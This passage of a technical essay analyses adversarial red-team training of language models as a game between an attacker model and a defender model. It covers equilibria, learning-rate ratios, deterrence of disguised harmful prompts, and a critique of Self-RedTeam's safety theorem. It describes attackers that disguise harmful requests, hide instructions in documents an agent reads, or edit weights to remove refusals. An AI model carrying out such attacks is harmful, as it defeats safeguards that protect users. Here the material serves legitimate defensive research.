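A fast defender keeps the attacker at this minimum. If the attacker moves to a small positive y, the defender's best response is x = −y. The attacker's slope, 2x + y, is then −y, so gradient ascent moves y back to zero. The harm along the defender's best responses is y² − 2y² + y²/2 = −y²/2, which is highest at y = 0. The origin is therefore the Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker as leader. With a released model, the defender moves first, so this point is spurious for the developer.

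Suppose the attacker can choose any y from −1 to 2. Training both models at equal speeds can settle at the origin, where measured harm is 0 on this scale. If the developer then releases the defender with x = 0, an attacker can choose y = 2 and cause harm of 2 rather than the measured 0. A better defender, with x = −0.25, would have limited the worst case to 1.06.

Freezing the defender and training only the attacker distinguishes the two games. In the first game, an attacker that starts slightly off zero returns to it. In the second, with η = 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.1, so y grows from 0.01 to above 1 in 49 steps. The attacker has to start slightly off zero because its gradient at y = 0 is zero.

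Attack success oscillates during training in both games, because f rises above and falls below its value at the origin as the pair rotates around the origin. The table gives the ratio of each peak's height above that value to the previous peak's, for small steps.

| τ | First game (the origin is the equilibrium sought) | Second game (the origin is spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 times as high | 0.09 times as high |
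| 2 | equally high | equally high |
| 3 | 0.27 times as high | 3.7 times as high |
| 4 | 0.09 times as high | 10.7 times as high |
| Above 11.66 | no repeated waves; harm settles at its level at the origin | no repeated waves; harm climbs until a limit stops it |

When the attacker and defender learn at the same speed, a developer who trusts the plot would draw the wrong conclusion in both games. In the first game, the plot shows growing oscillations around an equilibrium worth reaching. In the second, the oscillations die out and the plot flattens at a point that a new attacker can easily exploit.

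Alternating updates do not prevent this. With η = 0.1, the spurious point attracts training whenever τ is below 2.5, compared with 1.67 for simultaneous updates. In both games, alternating training at τ = 2 therefore converges to the origin, while simultaneous training spirals away from it.

### The rule for one parameter per player

The same calculation works for any smooth f with one parameter per player. The Jacobian has rows (−A, −B) and (τB, τC), so the trace is τC − A and the determinant is τ(B² − AC). If B² is below AC, no ratio makes the point stable. Otherwise, the signs of A and C determine what kind of point it is and which ratios make it stable.

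| A (curvature in x) | C (curvature in y) | Kind of point, if B² > AC | Attracts small-step GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Nash equilibrium | at every τ |
| Negative | Negative | Stackelberg, defender leads | if τ is above A/C |
| Positive | Positive | Stackelberg, attacker leads | if τ is below A/C |
| Negative | Positive | No equilibrium | never |

The threshold A/C is a ratio of two curvatures. In the second row, it is high when the defender gains a lot by leaving the point and the attacker's payoff has a shallow peak. A shallow peak gives the attacker a weak gradient, so the attacker needs a higher learning rate to reach its best response in time.

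With two or more parameters per player, training can also settle at points that are equilibria under neither order of commitment. Jin and colleagues construct one by adding two separate games together:

f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2 − x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

The first three terms are the second game above, and training on them converges to zero when τ is below 2. Training on the last three converges to zero when τ is above ½. Training on the whole game therefore converges to the origin when τ is between ½ and 2. The defender can lower the harm by changing x₂ alone, and the attacker can raise it by changing y₁ alone, so the origin is not an equilibrium when they choose simultaneously. It is also not an equilibrium when either player commits first.

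### What theorems establish about stable points

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, study the case of equal speeds. They assume that f is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the step size is below 1/L. Under these conditions, GDA converges to a linearly unstable stationary point from almost no starting point. They also prove that every strict local Nash equilibrium attracts GDA when the steps are small enough, and that some points that attract GDA are not local Nash equilibria.

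Their example of such a point is the origin in f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy. A/C is ¼ and B² = 0.36 exceeds AC = 0.25, so the origin is a Stackelberg point with the defender as leader. This failure to reach a Nash equilibrium would not harm a developer. According to Jin and colleagues, Mazumdar and Ratliff also showed in 2018 that stable points need not be Nash equilibria, in a setting that allows several players and payoffs that are not exact opposites.

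The optimistic method, which stops the circling in the bilinear game, can converge to more stationary points than GDA can. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that, for step sizes below 1/(2L), every point that is stable under GDA is also stable under the optimistic method, but the reverse does not hold. In one of their examples, f(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, simultaneous GDA at equal speeds spirals away from the origin. The optimistic method converges to it, even though the attacker is again at the minimum of its own payoff there.

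They also ran both methods from 10,000 random starting points on a polynomial with several stationary points. GDA reached the local Nash equilibrium in 78% of runs, stopped at a stable point of another kind in 19%, and did not converge in 3%. The optimistic method reached the equilibrium in 35% of runs and stopped at other points in 55%. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which point is which, so these percentages illustrate the problem only roughly. In a second experiment, with ten parameters and an equilibrium they had planted, the optimistic method reached the equilibrium in 87% of runs and GDA in 79%. A method that converges more often may therefore reach the equilibrium either more or less often, depending on the function.

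Since τ moves the two kinds of Stackelberg point in opposite directions, one might hope to find a ratio that is high enough for every game. Jin and colleagues prove that there is none. Their construction, for a ratio of 100, gives the game

f(x, y) = −x² + 0.2xy − 0.005y².

The worst-case harm is again x², but the attacker's payoff is so flat that training converges to the origin only if τ is above 200. Changing the signs of the two squared terms gives a game in which training converges to the spurious point whenever τ is below 200.

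Jin and colleagues show that, for GDA with vanishingly small steps on a twice-differentiable f, every strict local minimax point is stable once τ is large enough. Conversely, a stationary point that stays stable as τ grows without limit is a strict local minimax point, unless f has zero curvature in some direction of y. The proof uses the fact that the eigenvalues split into two groups when τ is large. One group depends on the curvature C, which describes how the attacker settles, and the other depends on the Schur complement, which describes how the defender moves once the attacker has settled.

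Jin and colleagues also analyse a method that replaces the fast attacker with a search for the best attack before every defender step. If f is smooth and the search always comes within ε of the greatest possible harm, the defender reaches a point where worst-case harm is nearly stationary. In their bound, one part of the error shrinks as 1/√T over T steps, while the other is proportional to ε and does not shrink with more steps. The guarantee applies to a version of the defender drawn at random from the run. It also requires each attack to be close to the best one anywhere, but gradient ascent on y may stop at a local maximum.

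### A finite ratio for each equilibrium

Learning rates used in practice have a finite ratio, and Fiez and Ratliff prove that a finite ratio is enough for any given point, provided that C and the Schur complement have no zero eigenvalues there. If the point is a strict local minimax point, it attracts small-step GDA at every ratio above some finite τ*. If it attracts GDA at equal speeds but is not a strict local minimax point, it becomes unstable at every ratio above some finite τ₀. When a game has finitely many strict local minimax points, they all attract small-step GDA at any ratio above the largest of their τ* values.

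This is compatible with the games that Jin and colleagues constructed, because they fixed the ratio first and then found a game in which it fails. Fiez and Ratliff choose the ratio to suit a given game. A developer also starts with a given game, but lacks the information needed to calculate the threshold τ*, which is the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives at the equilibrium. The developer has not yet found that equilibrium. The matrix is also very large, since its number of rows is the product of the two players' parameter counts, or 10¹⁸ for two models with a billion parameters each.

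A developer can only proceed by trial and error, for example by raising τ and seeing whether the pair leaves the point where it had settled, since a spurious point loses its stability once τ is large enough. The step size η would have to fall at the same time, because raising τ lengthens the attacker's steps, and the pair may leave a good equilibrium if those steps become too long. In the first game with τ = 100, simultaneous updates diverge from the origin unless η is below about 0.021.

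Fiez and Ratliff tested their thresholds on both kinds of game. For a four-parameter game that contains the first game above (up to scale and the sign of y), their formula gave τ* = 2. In simulation, training circled the equilibrium at τ = 2 and converged to it at τ = 2.5, 3, 5 and 10. They also built a polynomial game with two local Nash equilibria and, at the origin, a spurious point of the kind found by adding two games together. From the same starting point each time, training went to the spurious point at τ = 0.75, circled near it at τ = 2, and went to a local Nash equilibrium at τ = 5 and τ = 12.

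The ratio can also determine which of several legitimate equilibria training reaches. A third game from the same paper has eleven stationary points, including one local Nash equilibrium and two points that are only local minimax. Starting from (−10, −2), training at τ = 1 reached the Nash equilibrium at (10.57, −8.95). At higher ratios it stopped at the much closer minimax point (−11.03, −11.03). Putting these coordinates into the paper's formula gives f ≈ −2,760 at the Nash equilibrium and f ≈ −2,460 at the minimax point. The player that minimises f, the defender's counterpart, therefore ended up worse off when its opponent learned faster. The theorems guarantee that a high ratio removes spurious points, but they do not rank the remaining equilibria.

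In the paper's largest experiments, Fiez and Ratliff trained image generators against discriminators on the CIFAR-10 and CelebA datasets. They kept the generator's learning rate fixed and multiplied the discriminator's by τ. They scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. The table shows the average FID over three runs of 300,000 updates, with the weaker of two gradient penalties and the slowest-moving average of the generator's weights.

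| τ | FID on CIFAR-10 | FID on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.5 | 5.21 |

Most of the gain came from doubling the ratio once, and τ = 8 was worse than τ = 4 on both datasets. Similarly, the convergence rate in the first game rises up to a certain ratio and then declines. The resemblance is only suggestive, because FID measures image quality, not distance from an equilibrium. The networks also trained with RMSprop, which rescales gradients much as Adam does, and on losses that were not exact opposites. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that their theory does not strictly cover these runs.

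### What "local", "strict" and "stable" leave out

A strict local minimax point that attracts training sounds like a safe place to stop, but each of these terms limits the guarantee.

"Local" covers only small changes to the attacker y. A very different attacker, such as one that writes ciphers instead of role-play, may do far more harm. The convergence result is also local, covering only training that starts near the equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff point out that the region from which training converges could be arbitrarily small, and they leave general methods for estimating its size to later work.

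Neural networks usually violate the curvature conditions that "strict" requires, because many changes to the weights leave behaviour unchanged. For example, in a network with ReLU activations, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output, so f is exactly flat along that direction. Neither theorem about large τ then applies without further argument.

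Limits on the strategies cause a different problem. Ma and colleagues give an example from fair classification, in which a model tries to lower its worst loss over several categories. With two categories and a share y between 0 and 1 on the first, the function is

f(x, y) = xy − x³.

The point (0, 0) is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium, since the x player could gain by raising x if y stayed at 0. All the relevant second derivatives except B are zero there, so it does not meet the strict conditions. Gradient training can still approach it, but slowly. From x = −0.1 with y at its lower limit, and with η = 0.1, reducing the distance to 0.01 takes about 300 steps, and reaching 0.001 takes about 3,000 more. Near a strict equilibrium, each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of steps.

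A game may also have no local minimax point. Jin and colleagues show this with f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, with x and y both between −1 and 1. As in their example with cos y, two opposite attacks are equally good at x = 0, and any move by the defender weakens one and strengthens the other.

Training returns to a stable point after a small displacement, but a run may never come close enough to the point to be drawn in. Fiez and Ratliff note that even at a ratio where equilibria are the only stationary points that attract training, the pair may still end up in a cycle. In the game with eleven stationary points, runs from some starting positions had not reached an equilibrium after 75,000 steps, because they were either cycling or slowly crossing a flat region.

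### Attractors with no stationary point

The orbits in the bilinear game were fragile, since a small penalty or an extragradient step was enough to end them. Other cycles attract training from all sides. A small change to the bilinear game produces one:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε small and positive.

The only stationary point is still the origin. At equal speeds, small-step GDA follows dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³), a form of the van der Pol oscillator. The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Over one lap of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the distance grows when r² is below 4/3 and shrinks when r² is above 4/3. Every run that does not start at the origin therefore ends on nearly the same loop, with a radius of about 1.15.

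The best choice for a defender that commits first is x = 0, where the worst attacks are y = 1 and y = −1 and the harm is ε/4, or 0.025 when ε = 0.1. At the widest point of the loop, x is about 1.15 and an attacker can cause harm of at least 1.18. Speeding up the attacker narrows the defender's swing towards 0.04, but the loop persists at every finite τ. On a plot of attack success, the loop would look like a wave of constant height, and restarting the run from another point would produce the same wave.

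Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, show that such failures affect many methods, including noisy GDA, the extragradient and optimistic methods, alternating updates, and schedules in which each player takes several steps in turn. They assume that the noise averages to zero and has bounded variance, and that the step sizes shrink towards zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. In the long run, all these methods then track the same continuous-time equations. If those equations have an attracting loop, a run that comes near it stays near it with high probability with any of these methods.

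With a fixed step above roughly ε, the extragradient method escapes the loop in the example and converges to the origin. Once the step falls below that size, the loop attracts it as well. Escaping would not help the developer much anyway, because with x = 0 the attacker's payoff has a local minimum at the origin. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that success on bilinear games may be a poor guide to which methods will work on GANs. The same caution applies to the remedies for circling when developers apply them to language models.

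They also describe almost bilinear games in which an equilibrium attracts training that starts nearby, but an unstable loop surrounds it. With enough noise in the gradients, training is likely to move away from the equilibrium. In ordinary minimisation, by comparison, existing theory suggests that stochastic gradient descent reaches a stationary point and avoids the unstable ones.

### The cost of finding a solution

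A better algorithm could not remove every obstacle. Jin and colleagues note that finding a global minimax point of a general nonconvex-nonconcave function is NP-hard, which is one reason theorists turned to local solutions. In minimisation, this works because gradient descent finds approximately stationary points efficiently. But Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed that in min-max problems with constraints, even approximate local solutions are hard to find. Hsieh and colleagues summarise the result as the impossibility of reaching a stationary point in polynomial time. Letcher constructed games without constraints in which every deterministic method that meets some reasonable requirements may fail to converge.

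These worst-case results show that no general method can be guaranteed to work efficiently on every such game. They don't show whether the game between two particular language models is one of the hard ones. A developer can look for evidence in the trained pair, for instance by freezing the defender and measuring how much more an attacker can improve against it.

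## An ambiguous prompt: why a faster attacker is not enough

In the zero-sum games above, speeding up the attacker pushed the defender towards the choice with the lowest worst-case harm. This can fail when the attacker incurs penalties that don't benefit the defender, as in the following game with a single ambiguous prompt.

Some questions read the same whoever sends them, such as which cleaning products release poisonous gas when mixed. Suppose the defender answers such a question with probability p. Honest users send it all the time, so refusing costs the defender 1 in lost usefulness. The attacker sends it with probability q, and answering then costs the defender 4. For the attacker, an answer is worth 1, but passing as an honest user costs 0.2 whether or not the defender answers. On average,

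defender's loss = 4qp + (1 − p)

attacker's gain = q(p − 0.2).

### What commitment is worth

The defender's loss has slope 4q − 1 in p, so randomising is optimal for the defender only if q = 0.25. The attacker's gain has slope p − 0.2 in q, so randomising is optimal for the attacker only if p = 0.2. This pair is the only Nash equilibrium. If the defender always answered, the attacker would always attack. The defender would then refuse, the attacker would stop attacking, and the defender would go back to answering. At the equilibrium the loss is 4 × 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0.

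A defender that commits first can do better. If it answers with probability p below 0.2, attacking isn't worthwhile, so q = 0 and its loss is 1 − p. If p is above 0.2, the attacker always attacks and the loss is 1 + 3p. The loss falls towards 0.8 as p approaches 0.2 from below, then jumps to 1.6. The defender should therefore answer as often as it can without making the attack worthwhile. For example, answering 19% of the time gives a loss of 0.81.

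At exactly p = 0.2 the attacker is indifferent, so the outcome depends on how it breaks ties. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) distinguishes an optimistic version, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a pessimistic one, in which the follower breaks them against the leader. The optimistic version gives p = 0.2, q = 0 and a loss of 0.8. The pessimistic version has no best p, because the defender can always do slightly better by moving p closer to 0.2.

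Bernhard von Stengel defends the optimistic convention in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), where an inspector tries to deter violations with a limited number of inspections. If an indifferent follower chose the response that hurts the leader, the leader could shift its commitment slightly and make the other response strictly better for the follower. These inspection games have the same structure as the ambiguous prompt. An inspector who publicly commits to the Nash probability of inspection gets full compliance while inspections remain, although the inspectee would sometimes cheat if both sides chose at the same time.

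### Following one's own gradient

If each player follows the gradient of its own objective, simultaneous updates are

p′ = p − η(4q − 1) and q′ = q + τη(p − 0.2).

Let u = p − 0.2 and v = q − 0.25 be the distances from the Nash equilibrium. Then u changes in proportion to −v, and v in proportion to u, so (p, q) circles the equilibrium as in the two-style game. With very small steps, the path is an ellipse.

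In these variables the defender's loss is

1 + 4uv + 0.8v.

Over a full lap of the ellipse, both v and uv average to zero, so the average loss is exactly 1.0. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) proves a general version for two players with two options each. With very small steps, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium. Speeding up the attacker by a factor of τ changes the updates just as multiplying its payoffs by τ would. Since that multiplication does not move the equilibrium, the theorem holds at every timescale ratio.

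A fast attacker keeps p close to 0.2. At τ = 100, the widest orbit that fits within the limits has p between 0.15 and 0.25 and q between 0 and 0.5. If the attacker instead switches to its exact best response before every defender step, the defender raises p by η when there is no attack and lowers it by 3η when there is one. With η = 0.01, p can cycle through 0.175, 0.185, 0.195 and 0.205. The attacker attacks only at 0.205, and the average loss is 1.015.

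Stopping the run is then risky, because one of those four defenders would face constant attacks after release and lose 1.6. That defender answers only one percentage point more often than its predecessor. The other three would deter the attacker and lose between 0.80 and 0.83.

### The part of the slope that the defender leaves out

Let r(x) be the attacker's best response to defender x, and let ℓ be the defender's loss. A defender that commits first wants to minimise ℓ(x, r(x)), whose slope is

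∂ℓ/∂x + ∂ℓ/∂y · r′(x).

Gradient descent uses only the first part. In a zero-sum game, that is enough once the attacker plays its best response, because the second part is then zero. Economists call this result the envelope theorem, and it explains why a fast attacker was enough in the first quadratic game. John Danskin's version also covers cases where several attacks tie for most harmful. The worst-case harm then rises at the same rate as the harm from the tied attack whose harm rises fastest.

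The second part matters in the ambiguous-prompt game because q affects the defender's loss in a way that it doesn't affect the attacker's. The term 0.8v in the defender's loss doesn't contain p, so it contributes nothing to the defender's own gradient. But the defender controls that term indirectly, by making the attack unprofitable.

The attacker's response jumps from q = 0 to q = 1 at p = 0.2 and is flat on either side. The second part of the formula is therefore zero except at the jump, where it is undefined. Worst-case harm in a zero-sum game has no such jumps, because two attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. In a general-sum game, the attacker may be indifferent between options that differ greatly for the defender. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), on deceiving attackers about which targets are valuable, notes that these jumps are why standard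 methods for such games typically use integer programming.

### Differentiating through the response

Gradient methods become usable if the attacker responds smoothly. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves for one class of games that any positive amount of regularisation makes the follower's response differentiable. In the ambiguous-prompt game, suppose the attacker pays a KL penalty of weight β for departing from a reference that attacks half the time. Its best response becomes

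q = 1/(1 + exp(−(p − 0.2)/β)).

With β = 0.02, own-gradient training stops circling and, for small steps, converges at every timescale ratio. It converges to p = 0.178 and q = 0.25, where the defender's loss is still exactly 1.0, so convergence alone does not reduce that loss.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader the full slope. Write g for the attacker's gain. At a best response ∂g/∂y is zero, and differentiating that condition shows how the response shifts when x changes. For a defender that leads, the updates are

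x′ = x − η [∂ℓ/∂x − (∂²g/∂x∂y)(∂²g/∂y²)⁻¹ ∂ℓ/∂y]

y′ = y + τη ∂g/∂y.

The attacker still follows its ordinary gradient, and must learn faster than the defender because the formula assumes that it has nearly reached its best response. In the penalised game, the bracket becomes

4q − 1 + 4pq(1 − q)/β.

At the point where own-gradient training stopped, 4q − 1 is zero, but the added term is about 6.7, so the defender keeps lowering p. The defender settles at p = 0.133, where the attacker attacks only 3.4% of the time and the loss is 0.885.

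The loss doesn't reach 0.8 because this attacker sometimes attacks even when attacking doesn't increase its payoff. *Beyond Best Response* shows that such a follower needs a payoff gap of order β to clearly prefer one option, so the leader cannot break ties with an arbitrarily small shift. With β = 0.1, even the best commitment gives a loss of 0.986. A strong KL penalty on the attacker can therefore remove almost all of the benefit of leading.

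The extra term also helps in zero-sum games, since it vanishes only at the best response. In both quadratic games of the previous section, it turns the defender's slope into the slope along the attacker's stationary points. At any τ, the defender then moves towards the good point in the first game and away from the spurious point in the second. GDA needed τ above 2 to move towards the good point in the first game. Fiez and colleagues prove that in smooth zero-sum games, every stable stationary point of these dynamics in continuous time is a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

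Their guarantee is weaker for general-sum games, where training can cycle or settle at stable points that are not Stackelberg equilibria. When the follower's best response is always unique, though, the leader does at least as well at a Stackelberg equilibrium as at any Nash equilibrium. In their example of two firms choosing how much to produce, the formulas give the leader a profit one eighth higher than at the Nash equilibrium and the follower a profit about 40% lower.

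### The cost, and cheaper substitutes

For an attacker with a billion parameters, the matrix ∂²g/∂y² has 10¹⁸ entries. A trainer doesn't have to store it, because the update uses only the product of its inverse and one vector. *FOSSIL* (2025), a method for weighting training examples, describes the usual way to compute this product. Automatic differentiation can multiply the matrix by any vector, using computation proportional to the number of parameters, and the conjugate gradient method finds the required product from a series of these multiplications. This works only if the matrix has an inverse. If the network has flat directions, the matrix has no inverse unless the trainer adds some curvature.

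In reinforcement learning, sampled rewards are noisy, and Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that trainers cannot efficiently estimate these second derivatives from them. They instead train two copies of the follower. The first maximises only its own reward, while the second also gives a small weight w to reducing the leader's loss. The trainer measures how the follower's reward changes with x for each copy, subtracts the second slope from the first, and divides by w. In the penalised ambiguous-prompt game with w = 0.001, this gives 6.6 for the missing term, close to the exact value of 6.7.

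Zeng and colleagues also show that their bound on the squared gradient shrinks much more slowly when the follower's penalty is removed. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many steps with a fixed penalty, and about 1,000 times as many if the penalty fades away so that training solves the original problem. They tested the method on a small language model learning to write cheerful tweets, with the reward model as leader and the language model as follower. The method reached a better solution than comparable first-order methods.

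Unrolling avoids the inverse altogether. The defender simulates a few of the attacker's learning steps and differentiates through them. In the original ambiguous-prompt game without any penalty, suppose the defender looks ahead by one attacker step of size α, or several smaller steps that add up to α. It then minimises

4p(q + α(p − 0.2)) + 1 − p.

For a look-ahead α of up to 1.25 and small actual steps, training now converges to p = 0.2 and q = 0.25 − 0.2α instead of circling. The loss there is 1 − 0.16α, so a look-ahead of 1 gives 0.84 and one of 1.25 gives the full reduction to 0.8. The attacker's gain has no curvature, which leaves the implicit formula undefined, but unrolling still works.

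Training with a short look-ahead stops partway between the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. In LOLA, an earlier method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, a player anticipates one learning step of its opponent. Fiez and colleagues similarly observe that LOLA's stationary points may be neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria.

### "Stackelberg" training of language models

Several recent methods for language models are called Stackelberg methods but omit the implicit term. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a leader write a response and a follower write an alternative after seeing it. One network plays both roles, and a weight on the follower's part of the loss imitates a higher learning speed. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses separate leader and follower policies. The follower looks for an alternative response that makes an ensemble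 of preference models disagree, and the leader tries to write responses for which no such alternative exists. Two learning speeds are reasonable here because the game is zero-sum, so the envelope argument applies. Formenti and colleagues prove that a version with explicit probability tables converges to the unique equilibrium, but the proof does not extend to their neural version.

The name "Stackelberg" can also mislead. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) has a leader choose instructions for several follower models and trains the two sides in alternation. It describes the end point as one where neither the leader nor the followers can improve while the other side stays fixed, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg leader would also consider how the followers' behaviour would change in response to its instructions.

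Other work comes closer to anticipating the opponent's response. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language model updates only after its opponent has updated several times, so its reward reflects the opponent's learning and it needs no second derivatives. The experiments use small repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats the defender as the leader and looks for a model whose weights can be released and which keeps a low attack success rate after an attacker fine-tunes it. None of these methods applies the implicit gradient to a defender trained against a model that writes jailbreaks.

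### Rewards that separate the two equilibria

The omitted term can vanish even if the rewards are not exact opposites. At the attacker's best response, its gain g has zero slope in y, so subtracting a multiple of g from the defender's loss does not change the term. If the remainder depends only on x, the term is zero and the defender can safely follow its own gradient. In the ambiguous-prompt game, ℓ − 4g = (1 − p) + 0.8q. The defender's loss from refusing honest users, 1 − p, depends only on x, so it does not contribute to the omitted term. The attacker's penalty for disguise, which appears as 0.8q, makes the equilibria differ. If disguise carried no penalty, the defender would lose 1.0 with or without commitment. The penalty lowers a committed defender's loss to 0.8 but leaves the Nash loss at 1.0.

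Fiez and colleagues note that adversarial training is often general-sum because developers add regularisation and other terms to one side's objective. The usual additions to red-team rewards differ in how much they matter:

- A format bonus rewards the attacker for putting its prompt in the required form. If every kind of attack can earn it equally easily, it becomes a constant once the attacker has learned the format, and the equilibria stay together. If ciphers break the format more often than role-play does, the bonus acts as a cost on ciphers.
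- A faithfulness check stops the attacker from replacing a harmful request with an unrelated one. An absolute ban only shrinks the set of prompts, so the game among the remaining prompts can still be zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues come close to this by never letting an unfaithful prompt win against a faithful one. A graded penalty works like the cost of disguise.
- A KL penalty on the attacker is a private cost unless the defender's objective counts it as a gain, as it does in the game of Formenti and colleagues. The defender's own penalty passes the test if the trainer measures it on fixed prompts, but not if the trainer measures it on prompts that the attacker chooses.
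- Credit for finishing the original task arises when an attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI agent reads while working for a user. If only the defender earns this credit, an attack that derails the task hurts the defender without benefiting the attacker. The attacker may also want the task finished so that the user notices nothing, and then the two sides' interests partly coincide.

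*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) explicitly includes such terms in a defence against attackers who edit a model's weights to remove its refusals. The attacker's objective rewards harmful compliance but penalises the resources the attack uses and any drop in the model's general ability below a threshold. The defender can then succeed by making attacks too resource-intensive or too damaging to the model, even if some of them would still work.

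To deter attackers this way, the defender needs an accurate estimate of their payoffs. A defender that answers 19% of the time loses 0.81 if disguise lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2, but 1.57 if it lowers it by 0.15. Answering 14% of the time would limit the loss to 0.86 in both cases. After release, the developer can observe at most attackers' behaviour, not their payoffs. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) estimates the follower's reward from its behaviour, but the leader must watch the follower adapt to a series of changes. Format bonuses and KL penalties exist only during training, so a defender that learns to exploit them deters only its training partner.

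## Self-RedTeam: one model playing both sides

In the games described so far, the attacker and the defender had separate parameters. Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2025 and published at ICML in 2026, uses one language model for both. The model writes an attack under one instruction and answers it under another, so every update to its weights changes both players.

### Roles, rewards and updates

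Each round starts with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. For example, one seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless counterpart is a request for one that reads public government files. Half of the 26,000 training seeds are harmful. Half of each kind go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest. The attacker must disguise a harmful seed while keeping its intent, and make a harmless seed look suspicious without making it harmful. The harmless prompts are meant to stop the defender from refusing everything that looks dangerous.

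Both roles write out their reasoning before their public text, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees it. The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains h for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains k for refusing a harmful prompt or not refusing a harmless one, and loses k otherwise.

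| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + k |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | h − k |
| Harmful | Harmful | −h − k |
| Harmless | Harmless and not a refusal | h + k |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − k |
| Harmless | Harmful | −h + k |

The attacker receives the negative of these amounts. Two other terms do not cancel. Each role gains or loses a fixed amount depending on whether its output has the required format, and the attacker also gains or loses depending on whether its rewrite keeps the seed's label.

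The training algorithm is REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that keeps PPO's clipping but needs no second network to predict rewards. It includes a KL penalty, with weight 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. The trainer then subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, separately for attacker and defender outputs, which Liu and colleagues found particularly important for good performance. Both roles' gradients go into the same update of the shared weights.

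Training on these rewards alone made the model terse. One Llama model's answers on a chat benchmark became about 75% shorter. The main version of Self-RedTeam therefore adds supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 30,000 of the starting model's own answers to ordinary prompts.

### What Theorem 1 proves

The safety theorem concerns a simpler game without the format and faithfulness terms. Let V(a, d) be the defender's average reward when attacker a meets defender d. An unsafe answer earns −1, a safe one earns 0 or more, and a refusal is always safe. According to Theorem 1, if (a*, d*) is a Nash equilibrium, then d* answers every prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

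1. Suppose d* gives an unsafe answer to some prompt p. An attacker that always sends p would then hold the defender to −1.
2. At a Nash equilibrium, no attacker does better against d* than a* does, so V(a*, d*) is also at most −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything earns at least 0 against a*.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so (a*, d*) is not a Nash equilibrium after all.

Step 2 lets the attacker switch to any prompt, which a local equilibrium does not justify, because the attacker that always sends p may have weights far from a*. This distance would not matter if the attacker could set the probability of each prompt separately. V is linear in those probabilities, so moving even a tiny share of them onto p would help the attacker. But a small change in a network's weights shifts the probabilities of many prompts at once, and there may be no small change that makes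 p more likely without spoiling attacks that already work.

Sampling adds a practical obstacle because the attacker learns only from prompts it has written. One pass through the dataset gives it about 13,000 seeds to rewrite, so a prompt it writes once in a million attempts has about a 1.3% chance of appearing in that pass.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but a language model usually samples its answers. With sampling, the argument bounds only the average reward. Suppose the attacker never sends a prompt p, which has a safe and helpful answer worth 1 and a dangerous answer worth −1. A defender that gives each answer half the time averages 0 on p. If the attacker already holds the defender to 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by sending p, so this defender can be part of a Nash equilibrium, though not of a subgame-perfect one. The theorem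 holds exactly for prompts on which no answer earns more than 0, because any chance of an unsafe answer would then bring the average below 0, and the attacker would gain by sending the prompt.

Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training converges to one. The published summary of co-author Natasha Jaques's talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, omits this caveat and claims that game theory guarantees a defender that can handle any adversarial prompt.

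The appendix also treats the two terms that do not cancel as approximations to constraints. Valid attackers must follow the format and be able to write harmless prompts, and valid defenders must follow the format and not refuse harmless prompts. With hard constraints the game is zero-sum again, and Liu and colleagues say the theorem applies "verbatim" against every valid attacker. The proof needs a repair first, because the defender in step 3 refuses everything, so it is not a valid defender. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely can replace it, provided the network can represent one.

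They add that strong enough penalties bring the solution of the trained game close to that of the constrained game. However, gradient training may not find either solution.

### Always refusing as an equilibrium

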